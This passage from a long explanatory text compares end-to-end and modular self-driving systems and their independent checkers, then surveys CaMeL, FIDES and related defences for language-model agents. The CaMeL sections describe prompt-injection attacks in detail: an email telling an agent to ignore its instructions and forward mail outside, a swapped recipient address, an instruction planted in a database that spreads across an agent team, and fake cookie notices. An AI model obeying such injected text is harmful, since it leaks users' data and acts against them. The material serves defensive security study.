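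Investigators could have traced much less if either car had used a single end-to-end network. Safety engineers often draw a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine to cause an accident. Pitale and colleagues note that a traditional fault tree would typically show an end-to-end AI component as a single box.

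## End-to-end driving and the return of separate checkers

Several carmakers adopted end-to-end networks even though they knew these would be harder to debug. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) reports that in 2024 Tesla replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code in its Full Self-Driving software with a single neural network. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, explained why in a 2025 conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, and granted that the old modular design had been much easier to debug.

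His first reason is that nobody can write down good driving as rules. Suppose a large puddle covers a car's lane. If the road ahead is empty and visibility is good, most people would go around it, even though driving into the oncoming lane is usually a terrible idea. A programmer would have to assign numbers to the unpleasantness of the puddle and the risk of the oncoming lane, and the right numbers change with speed, visibility and traffic. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (2021) similarly compares hand-built driving planners to expert systems, which were notoriously brittle.

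Elluswamy's second reason is that the interface between perception and planning is poorly defined and loses information. If the perception module assigns a 60% probability to a shape being a pedestrian, it has to pass on that uncertainty in a form that every later module can use.

The third concerns training and appears in a post by Elluswamy that qwagrox reproduces in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*. A network learns by comparing its output with the desired output and working backwards to calculate how each internal number should change. In an end-to-end network, these corrections, called gradients, flow from the steering and braking back to the camera input, so a badly timed turn can change how the network processes images. In a modular car, engineers often train the perception module to score well on detection tests that have little to do with planning.

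Elluswamy showed a video in which the car ahead loses control on a highway. The Tesla brakes firmly before that car hits the barrier and bounces back into its lane. One clip chosen by the company can't show how often this works, but it would be hard to write a rule that produced the same behaviour.

Engineers who train a car on human driving still have to decide what good driving is. Human drivers often roll through stop signs, so Tesla had to remove those examples from its training data. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) conclude in *Autonomous decisions* that the hand-written code has moved from the car into the preparation of the data, where bugs may be harder to find. They run Mobileye, which sells a competing design.

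### One network or several trained together

"End-to-end" now describes two different designs. In the narrow sense, a network turns camera images directly into steering and braking. But Guan, Liu and colleagues point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) that many recent systems keep recognisable parts for detection, mapping, prediction and planning, which are all trained together to serve the final plan.

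The second design has separate parts, but training them together changes what the interfaces between them mean. In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Yoshida reports that Mathias Pillin, chief technology officer of the car supplier Bosch's mobility business, promoted such a system at a conference and described its interfaces' ability to adapt during training as an advantage. For an inspector this is a drawback, because the numbers passed between two parts can come to mean something no engineer specified. Koopman told Yoshida that such a system needs a layer in the middle that people can "wiretap".

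Developers can also have a network produce extra outputs. Tesla's can produce a three-dimensional map of occupied space, a list of objects or an explanation in plain language. These help with debugging, but according to Elluswamy only the control actions matter in the car. If the extra outputs include a pedestrian and the car then drives at her, they show that the network could detect her but not whether the steering used that information. Uber's planner, by contrast, could use only what was on its list of objects, so investigators knew what information it had.

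Engineers can still trace some faults in these networks. *Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models* (2023) found that several research models had learned a shortcut: when the car drifted off course, they steered it towards the next navigation point on the route. This brought the car back to its lane if the point was close, but could make it cut a corner if the point was far away. The researchers linked the shortcut to one part of the network, the decoder, and reduced it by using a different type of decoder. Tracing this fault took a research project across several models, whereas the Tempe investigators could read the changing labels in a log.

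### How much data safety needs

The main mathematical case against end-to-end driving came from Mobileye, years before Tesla switched to it. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) start with testing. Suppose the target is one failure in 100 million examples. A system that fails twice as often fails about once in 50 million, and testers who use far fewer examples than that cannot distinguish it from one that meets the target. Testing therefore requires at least tens of millions of examples, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect training to need several orders of magnitude more.

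Now suppose that a car fails to detect a vehicle only if its camera and its radar both miss it. Then

P(both miss) ≤ c × P(camera misses) × P(radar misses),

where c limits how much likelier a radar miss becomes once the camera has missed. If each sensor misses one vehicle in 10,000 and c is 1.1, both miss about one in 90 million. By the paper's formula, roughly 150,000 examples without a miss by either sensor would establish this with 95% confidence. A single network would need more than a billion examples without a failure. Each further independent part multiplies the advantage, which is why the paper calls the difference exponential.

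The shortcut depends on the value of c, which was about 100 for the two control channels with a 1% share of common causes. Measuring c directly requires cases where both sensors miss, which occur only once in 90 million examples at the rate above. The shortcut therefore assumes a value that would take a great deal of data to test. Engineers can reduce the data needed by collecting camera misses and testing the radar on them, but only for the kinds of misses they know how to find.

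The paper also assumes that a detector is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than one elsewhere, because dangerous vehicles are close and easy to see. That is reasonable for a truck straight ahead, but in San Francisco, the woman was so close to the Cruise taxi that the taxi's body partly hid her from the lidar.

Later theory suggests a smaller difference, though it concerns models that reason in repeated steps, not cars. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that if training shows the intermediate steps, the number of examples needed does not grow with the number of steps. If training shows only final answers, the number of examples grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, not exponentially. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs tasks where learning the final answer requires no examples but learning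 the single step requires arbitrarily many. So readable intermediate steps often help, but the enormous reduction in examples shown in 2016 comes from parts that fail independently.

In 2024 Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also considered a fleet of a million cars that each drive an hour a day, with 1,000 rare situations that each cause one failure per billion hours of driving. The fleet then has about one failure a day. To make failures ten times rarer, the company has to fix 900 of the situations, which they estimate would take around three years. This is too optimistic on their own assumptions, because discoveries slow down as the list shrinks. With 200 situations left, the fleet encounters one only every five days. Fixing all 900 takes a little over six years, even if every repair works and breaks nothing else.

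The same calculation explains why Tesla values its fleet so highly. Ten million cars would finish in under eight months. But Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledge that nobody knows how many rare situations there are.

### A following distance with a proof

Mobileye's alternative to counting miles is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of planning rules that engineers can check mathematically. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) describe it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

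The first rule requires a safe following distance. The calculation assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably could. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, may even be accelerating during that time, and then brakes only moderately. The minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's highest acceleration while it responds, b is the least it will then brake, and B is the most the front car will brake.

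Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.25 metres while it responds and 55.1 metres while it brakes. The front car needs 25 metres to stop. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

The proof that this works starts with the rear car at a safe distance. If the distance becomes unsafe, the car responds as described, and the formula guarantees that it either regains a safe distance or stops before it hits anything. The same reasoning applies each time the distance becomes unsafe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised the rules for movement along a lane in a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved that they prevent collisions.

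The guarantee holds only as long as the assumptions do. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres and the rear car may hit it. Engineers could assume that the front car might stop instantly, but the safe distance would then rise to 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the assumed values. A car that follows RSS can still hurt people. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light too close for the car to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS.

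RSS is useful for an end-to-end car because its rules don't depend on how the planner works. An independent checker can calculate the distances for a path proposed by a neural network and reject the path if it is unsafe, much as Simplex checks a complex controller.

### Who can overrule the network

Most large developers now combine a learned driver with some separate structure. Tesla's design has the least. Waymo describes its design in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Mobileye in *Compound AI*, and the chipmaker NVIDIA on its product pages. Agarwal (2026) describes General Motors' system in *Compound AI*.

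| Company | Trained end to end | Separate | What can overrule what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Everything from images to steering and acceleration | No checker in Elluswamy's account | A human driver, in supervised cars |
| Waymo | Perception, prediction and choice of path | Validation layer in the car | Validation layer can block a path |
| Mobileye | Individual components | Sensing, planning and control; RSS | Checks can replace one component's answer with another's |
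| NVIDIA | One of two complete driving systems | A certified modular system and guardrails | Guardrails can switch to a fallback plan |
| GM | Shared perception and choice of path | Guardrails for physics, road space and safety margins | Guardrails act on the chosen path |

Waymo once used many specialised models, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, but has merged them into a few large ones. Its main model has a fast part that combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower part that interprets unusual scenes, such as a vehicle on fire beside an otherwise clear lane. The model is trained end to end, but it also outputs objects and road features in a readable form so that other software can check its plans. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems had not met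 the company's safety bar. Axios notes that high safety standards also favour Waymo, which has a long head start.

Mobileye keeps the most separation between its systems. Its slides describe how to combine three systems when a majority vote won't work, for example because three estimates of a lane's position may all differ slightly. A primary system estimates where the lane is, a guardian checks whether that estimate is valid, and a fallback supplies another estimate if the guardian rejects the first. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three fail together. If each fails once in 10,000 cases and the failures are independent, the combination fails at most about three times in 100 million.

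NVIDIA's arrangement is closer to Simplex. A diagram in an NVIDIA brochure shows an end-to-end model and a modular system side by side, with guardrails that pass either the network's validated plan or a fallback plan to the controls. Marco Pavone, who leads NVIDIA's self-driving research, says new safeguards are needed because end-to-end development rules out traditional methods of building and verifying a system from its parts (NVIDIA's announcement of its Halos safety system).

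GM and Mobileye both call their designs "compound AI", but they mean different things by it. Mobileye develops sensing, planning and control separately. In GM's design, the parts that choose a path, list objects and draw the map all take their input from one shared network. The readable object lists should help engineers trace faults, and sharing a network makes training more efficient, but it also gives the parts a common point of failure.

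### How developers argue that the cars are safe

Engineers have tried to adapt their older methods to networks with no obvious parts. One method is to score each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. Pitale and colleagues at NVIDIA applied it to the inner stages of an end-to-end system. A phantom pedestrian caused by storing the network's numbers too coarsely scored 9 × 7 × 4 = 252. Adding a monitor for unfamiliar or uncertain situations cut the detection score from 4 to 1 and the total to 63.

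These scores come from expert judgment, not from tests. In nearly every case, the improvement comes entirely from assuming that the new safeguard makes the failure almost certain to be noticed. The exercise is good for finding places where a monitor might help, but it can't show that the monitor works.

A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety-case template for end-to-end cars, developed with an engineer from Wayve, a company that builds them. The template divides the argument into requirements, testing and monitoring after release, and subdivides each, for example into people, methods and measurements. It also records "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false.

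The template breaks down the process of building the car, not the car itself. A reviewer can use it to check that somebody examined the training data for missing types of road user, but still has to rely on tests of the whole network to find out whether the car will brake for those road users.

The remaining evidence is statistics from the road, and Waymo has the most. In December 2025, after well over 100 million driverless miles, it reported less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. By August 2026 the total had passed 200 million miles, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

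This is strong evidence about serious injuries, and no argument from architecture can replace it. It is weaker evidence about very rare events. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a target of one death per billion hours of driving, and calculated that demonstrating it would take about 30 billion miles, which is 150 times Waymo's total. They also argued that the count must restart after any change to the planning software, because the change might have introduced a new failure.

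Restarting the safety record after every small update seems too strict, but there is a good case for it when a company replaces most of its models. Koopman told Yoshida that a Waymo car running on end-to-end AI would be "a completely different vehicle", and that claims to carry over its old safety record would be suspect. Waymo's 200 million miles cover several generations of software, so the average may not describe the current one.

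### Tracing and repairing a learned driver

When Waymo's cars drive badly, a model called the Critic flags the event. The company generates a better alternative, trains the driving software on it, and tests the updated software in simulation before releasing it. Tesla reruns old failures through new networks. In one of Elluswamy's examples, the original car passed rather close to a pedestrian, and the newer network starts to move the car aside as soon as the pedestrian emerges from behind a parked car.

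Uber also replayed the Tempe crash through its revised software, but it could name the rule it had changed. Retraining adjusts numbers throughout a network, so a fix for how the car responds to one pedestrian might change how it behaves at a junction. This approach is workable, but it requires both companies to retest large collections of old cases. Mauricio Muñoz, a research engineer at AI Sweden, told Yoshida that finding where an end-to-end system went wrong is "just short of impossible".

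Outsiders have even less information. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, had seen a series of videos of Waymo cars turning into oncoming traffic, and suspected that the company had started using end-to-end learning in some of its cars. When Yoshida asked whether Waymo had deployed its experimental end-to-end model, the company replied that pure end-to-end models weren't enough, which didn't answer the question. Cummings could only guess which kind of system had made the turns, though a crash investigator with access to the records would learn more.

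### What a checker can miss

A checker can reject a path towards a pedestrian only if its inputs show the pedestrian. Waymo's main model supplies some of the signals used to validate its own paths, although Waymo calls the validation layer independent. If the model fails to detect a pedestrian, it may propose a path through that person and supply signals that make the path look clear. GM's guardrails can have the same problem when they use lists of objects from the network that also guides the choice of path.

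A safety proof does not protect against errors in perception data. With typical values, RSS requires a car to stay about half a metre from a stationary pedestrian, but about 2.4 metres from one walking towards its path at 1.4 metres per second. Uber's software repeatedly treated a walking woman as stationary. An RSS checker using that data would have calculated far too small a distance and approved a dangerous path, even though it applied its rules correctly.

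Different sensors reduce the risk of a driving system and its checker failing together more than extra software does. Waymo's radar can work through fog that blinds a camera, and its lidar measures distance without recognising the object. A checker added to a camera-only car would lose sight of a pedestrian in glare at the same moment as the driving system. Even with separate sensors, both systems may fail together if the same company labels their training data and leaves out the same rare kind of road user.

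Waymo's tests of its driver raise a similar question. The company says that without a good Critic, the driver risks "grading its own homework", but it builds the driver, the Critic and the simulator from the same underlying model. If that model misrepresents how cyclists behave, the error could affect how the car drives, which cyclists it meets in simulation and how the Critic grades its driving. Testing on real roads is valuable partly because it exposes the driver to cyclists that the model did not generate.

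A checker with a fixed rule against entering the oncoming lane would stop the car from going around Elluswamy's puddle. Its designers could write exceptions, but these would require the same judgments about visibility and risk that led Tesla to give up on rules. Waymo addresses this by using AI in the validation layer as well, alongside fixed limits from physics and traffic law. That lets the checker handle more situations, but engineers cannot verify a learned judgment that the oncoming lane is empty the way they can verify a braking distance.

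## CaMeL: security guarantees around an untrusted language model

The checkers in self-driving cars guard against mistakes, but an AI agent that reads email and web pages also needs protection from people who write text to mislead it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an office worker who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, an attack that succeeds if the agent treats a stranger's text as an order from its user.

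The attack works because a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email in one stream of tokens, with no separate channel for commands. Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to ignore any instructions between them. But the markers are just more text, and the training only makes the model less likely to obey the stranger. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack after SQL injection, in which somebody types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, writes that language models have no reliable equivalent.

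Many developers use filters that try to recognise malicious text. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one called PIGuard, which stopped every standard attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. Another model then rewrote the attacks over six rounds, using only feedback on which versions had worked, and 28% of the new attacks succeeded. Willison argues that even a 99% detection rate is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

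### A program written before the data arrives

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed a different approach in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind. They accept that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and limit what a fooled model can do. Their system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), extends a design that Willison had published in 2023. It has three main parts:

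- The privileged model reads the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees outside text.
- The quarantined model reads outside text and extracts the values that the program asks for. It has no tools, meaning functions such as sending an email or opening a file.
- The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

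In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain his address and the document's name. The privileged model might write:

```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes)
name     = ask_quarantined("Find the document's name", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
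send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes instructing the agent to delete every file. The line may mislead the quarantined model, but that model cannot delete anything, and the program contains no command to delete files.

A cleverer attacker replaces Bob's address with their own. The program then runs as planned but sends the document to the attacker. Willison's original design had this weakness, and CaMeL addresses it with capabilities, which are tags that the interpreter attaches to each value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tags record a value's sources and who may read it. The address came from the notes, so its tag marks it as untrusted. If only Bob and three colleagues may read the document, a policy can allow the email only if it goes to one of those four people. The attacker's address fails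 this check, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

CaMeL's design is close to Simplex, the robot design in which a simple, verified part can overrule a complex one. Engineers have to trust the interpreter and the policies, but not the quarantined model. They can also read the program before it runs, which allows some of the inspection that end-to-end systems lack.

### What CaMeL guarantees

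*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the central guarantee, control-flow integrity. The agent may make only the tool calls in a plan, and only the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions, may determine that plan. Outside data can still select among branches already in the plan. If the plan is to reply today when a message is urgent and tomorrow otherwise, a stranger can make a message look urgent but cannot add a third option. CaMeL's second guarantee is that the interpreter enforces the policies on every tool call.

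Neither guarantee ensures that the result is correct. An attacker who changes the document's name in the notes could make the agent send Bob the wrong file, and the policy would allow it if Bob may read that file too. The quarantined model can also write a misleading summary. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that a summary might repeat a hidden instruction to a human reader, who then carries it out. The privileged model also treats the user's request as legitimate, even if the user intends harm or has pasted in an attacker's text.

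The hardest cases are requests that let outside text choose the agent's actions, such as "do everything on my to-do list" when the list is on a web page. Ma and colleagues found that such requests were the most dangerous for undefended agents. On GPT-4o-mini, standard attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when outside content determined the action and 43.3% when the user specified everything. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL on a request to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies switched off, the privileged model twice wrote a loop that could call any tool the file named. This gave the attacker the control that CaMeL was supposed to remove, even though the model still wrote its plan first.

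### Results on AgentDojo

Most of the evidence about CaMeL comes from AgentDojo, which tests agents in simulated workplaces where they handle email and files, a bank account, travel bookings or workplace chat. The original version, described in *AgentDojo* (2024), had 97 tasks and 629 security tests. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the attacks appear inside realistic content, such as the body of an email. After the agent finishes, a program checks what changed, for example whether money left the account.

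*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) cites published results in which CaMeL with GPT-4o solved 53.6% of tasks when it was not under attack, and none of the attacks against it succeeded. In the paper's own tests, undefended GPT-4o solved 83.0% of tasks, but 57.7% of attacks succeeded.

AgentDojo's standard attacks are weak, so stopping all of them is not strong evidence of security. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also stopped all of them by having a language model delete suspicious text from the tools' output, and their agent solved 74.1% of tasks. But such a filter offers no guarantee, and PIGuard's results show how much protection a filter can lose when attackers adapt. Ma and colleagues judged CaMeL the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested, although it caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models.

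Garby and colleagues separated the effect of planning in advance on task success from the effect of the policies. With its policies off, CaMeL solved 67% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, it solved 37.5% with either model. The drop is large, though the figures are rough because there were only 16 tasks, each run three times.

They also found that planning in advance should be enough to stop about two-thirds of the banking attacks. If the user asks for a summary of recent transactions, the program has no reason to include a payment, so an attacker has no payment to redirect. The policies matter in the remaining third. For example, a user may ask the agent to pay a bill whose amount and payee are in a file. Forbidding outside data from directing a payment makes this task impossible, but permitting it may also let the agent pay a forged bill.

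Planning in advance can cause fewer failures when the model is better. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks with the policies turned off. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most of the failures occurred because the program's plan was fixed before it had read any data. A better planner can anticipate more situations, but a strict policy will still conflict with a task that depends on outside data.

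Better models may also need less protection. In a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams of agents, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as general immunity, since attacks succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition. CaMeL's main advantage is that its protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

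CaMeL is also slower and more expensive. Debenedetti and colleagues report that it uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on AgentDojo. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL takes 10 to 100 times as long as an undefended agent.

### Who writes the policies

Somebody has to write the policy for each tool and keep it up to date. Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools will end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. DEC had a similar problem with XCON. A new tool can also make an old policy inadequate even if nobody edits the policy, so policies lack semantic modularity. For instance, a strict rule about email will not protect the meeting notes if somebody adds a calendar tool that sends the notes with invitations.

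CaMeL can ask the user when a policy doesn't settle a case, but people get tired of answering. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this "user fatigue" in a passage Willison quotes, and Willison mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. In Bob's case, the user would have to notice that the address on the screen was not Bob's, and may not look closely after approving twenty harmless emails that day.

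To reduce the number of requests to the user, Tallam and Miller suggest sorting tools into three risk levels. The agent could read public or openly shared data after a basic check. It would need a quick confirmation before using untrusted data to change the user's own files, and stronger approval for anything irreversible, such as a bank transfer. Somebody would still have to decide which level each tool belongs to.

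### Tracking information more reliably

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, an older security method that labels data and uses the labels to restrict where the data can go. The tracking is easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues describe a program that must keep a customer's bank balance secret. In a simplified version, a variable called `rich` starts as true, and the program changes it to false if the balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the program makes that change. When the balance is high, the variable stays true and unmarked, so the program can send an email that reveals the customer is rich.

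An attacker cannot write this program directly, because the privileged model never reads the attacker's text. Still, the tracking is supposed to work for any program the privileged model might write. Garby and colleagues found another leak in the way CaMeL retries failed programs. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

They responded with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and used the proof checker Lean to prove that its label tracking is sound. With GPT-5.2 and enforcement on, their agent solved 36 of 48 runs of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Part of the gain comes from letting the agent declare, before it sees any outside data, that it will trust a particular value, such as the contents of a bill the user wants to pay. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded,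 and both used a forged payment request in a file the agent had decided to trust. The proof does not cover the agent's decisions about what to trust.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, is more flexible than CaMeL because it plans one step at a time. It labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret. Once the planner has read something untrusted, policies can stop it from taking consequential actions. To avoid this, FIDES hides untrusted results in variables, and can use a quarantined model to extract a specific piece of information from them in a fixed format. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner under policy enforcement.

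CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, keeps CaMeL's complete program and adds a check before it runs. If a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the program reached the disconnection. CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of its possible states and searches every path for a violation. If it finds one, it describes the path to the privileged model, which can add the missing step. The map treats loops as if they could run any number of times, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs.

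### Secure agents in an insecure team

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a team of agents can be insecure even if each agent runs CaMeL. In their test, which they ran with policies turned off, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for details of job applicants, then told a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

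The database agent and the coordinator followed their original plans. But the coordinator put the summary, which included the attacker's instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the entire message as a request from its user, so its privileged model read the instruction and added an email to the plan. As with the Mars Polar Lander, the system failed even though each part met its own specification.

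The repair changed the interface so that each agent sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter blocks any call that puts a tool's output in the instructions. On the 949 attacks, the average success rate across five models was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the new interface.

### Agents that use a screen

Planning in advance is harder for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. They normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one, which exposes the planner to everything on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a complete program instead, with branches for situations such as a missing button or a login page. The programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo.

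The protected agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62 of 109 tasks when given five attempts at each, and 31 when given only one. Foerster and colleagues describe the five-attempt result as retaining 57% of the undefended agent's performance. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while a version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it called the planner again at every step.

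The many branches give attackers more to exploit. A web-browsing program usually includes a step that closes cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website. The attacker did not have to add any action to the plan. Policies are little help because a rule can limit who receives an email, but a click at a certain point on the screen could do anything. Two extra defences, one that inspected the page's code and one that asked a second model, did not stop all of these attacks.

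### From prototypes to products

Researchers have released code for both CaMeL and FIDES, but that does not show that Google or Microsoft uses these designs in its own products. The evidence for the designs comes from benchmarks and staged attacks. Companies also have a commercial reason to hesitate to adopt them, since customers want assistants that can handle almost any request, and a strict policy makes some requests impossible to fulfill.

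Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs, with restrictions suited to each. For example, a customer service agent might only be able to choose from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order or to the password settings. If the agent never reads the results of those actions, outside text cannot influence it.

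## Chains and teams of language models

CaMeL is a compound AI system because it runs two language models inside ordinary software. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) defines a compound AI system as one that tackles a task with several interacting components, such as repeated calls to a model, a search tool or a program that runs code. It argues that many of the best results in AI were coming from clever engineering around models, not only from larger models. Google's AlphaCode 2, for example, generated up to a million candidate programs for a coding problem, then filtered and scored them.

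Part of the case for building systems around language models is cost. Suppose a model solves 30% of contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise this to 35%. Sampling many answers from the existing model and testing each one might raise it to 80%. A system can also look up recent information, restrict each user to the files they have permission to read, and spend more on a legal opinion than on completing a line of code.

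Their argument about control and trust matters most for safety. Training influences a neural network, but it is nearly impossible to guarantee that the network will avoid a particular behaviour. A developer who builds a system around the network can filter its outputs, check facts automatically or make it cite sources. These measures reflect the old hopes for inspection and independent backup in modular systems. Zaharia and colleagues expected compound systems to remain a leading approach even as models improved, though they acknowledged that such systems are harder to debug and can create unforeseen security risks.

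### General models in narrow roles

Some parts of a compound system are modules in the traditional sense. A code interpreter, for example, has a defined job and interface, and engineers can test it separately. By contrast, a team's "manager", "programmer" and "tester" might all be the same language model with different instructions. Only those instructions define their roles, so the tester can rewrite the program and the manager can skip the test.

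The models also communicate in free text, so a message can contain a result, a guess, a command or an instruction hidden by an outsider. By contrast, the interface in Fettke and Reisig's refund department let through only a customer, an article and a name. People can read free text, but it doesn't limit how one part of the system can affect another.

Compound systems have much more syntactic modularity than semantic modularity. A developer can often replace one model with another by changing a line of code, but Zaharia and colleagues explain that a model that writes search queries should ideally learn to suit its particular search tool, and the tool should learn to suit the model. Their example of a way to do this is DSPy, a framework that automatically adjusts the instructions for every part to raise the whole system's score. They compare the effect to end-to-end training. This tuning therefore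 brings back the problem that Sculley and colleagues described, because a new search tool may not suit queries that DSPy tuned for the old one.

### A million steps without an error

The best case for dividing work among language models comes from a system called MAKER. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually succeeded with five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

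MAKER calls a model separately for each move. Each call contains the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The call leaves out the rest of the history so that old moves cannot distract the model. MAKER repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other before moving on to the next move.

To see why this works, suppose each vote is right with probability p, and every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Any series of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a series in which the wrong answer wins, and this series is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times as likely. The odds in favour of the right answer are therefore (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1, and the probability of getting all s steps right is

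(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

If p is 0.99, a single vote has odds of 99 to 1 of being correct, and a million steps without voting would contain about 10,000 mistakes. A lead of three votes raises the odds to 99³, or about 970,000 to 1. At those odds, the whole puzzle would contain about one mistake on average, and the chance of a perfect run would be 34%. A lead of four raises the odds to about 96 million to 1 and the chance of a perfect run to 99%.

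The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so long tasks cost little more per step than short ones. This holds only if the pieces are small, because MAKER counts two answers as the same vote only if they match exactly. A model that gets 99% of single moves right would get a block of 1,000 moves entirely right about once in 23,000 attempts. By the paper's formulas, solving the puzzle in blocks of that size would cost more than 10,000 times as much as solving it one move at a time.

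Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that made roughly one error in 1,000 steps on answers of normal length. A lead of three votes was enough for MAKER to get every move right. The researchers also argue that such extreme decomposition could make AI safer, because each call receives very little information and can do very little. This makes calls easier to audit and restrict, and gives the agents few opportunities to work together against their users. MAKER also allows part-by-part testing. Before the full run, the team estimated the error rate from 10,000 randomly chosen steps.

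### What the votes depend on

The puzzle suited this method unusually well because the steps to solve it were already known. The prompt tells the model to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if that disk did not move last time, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional program could do the same. They wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan rather than devise one.

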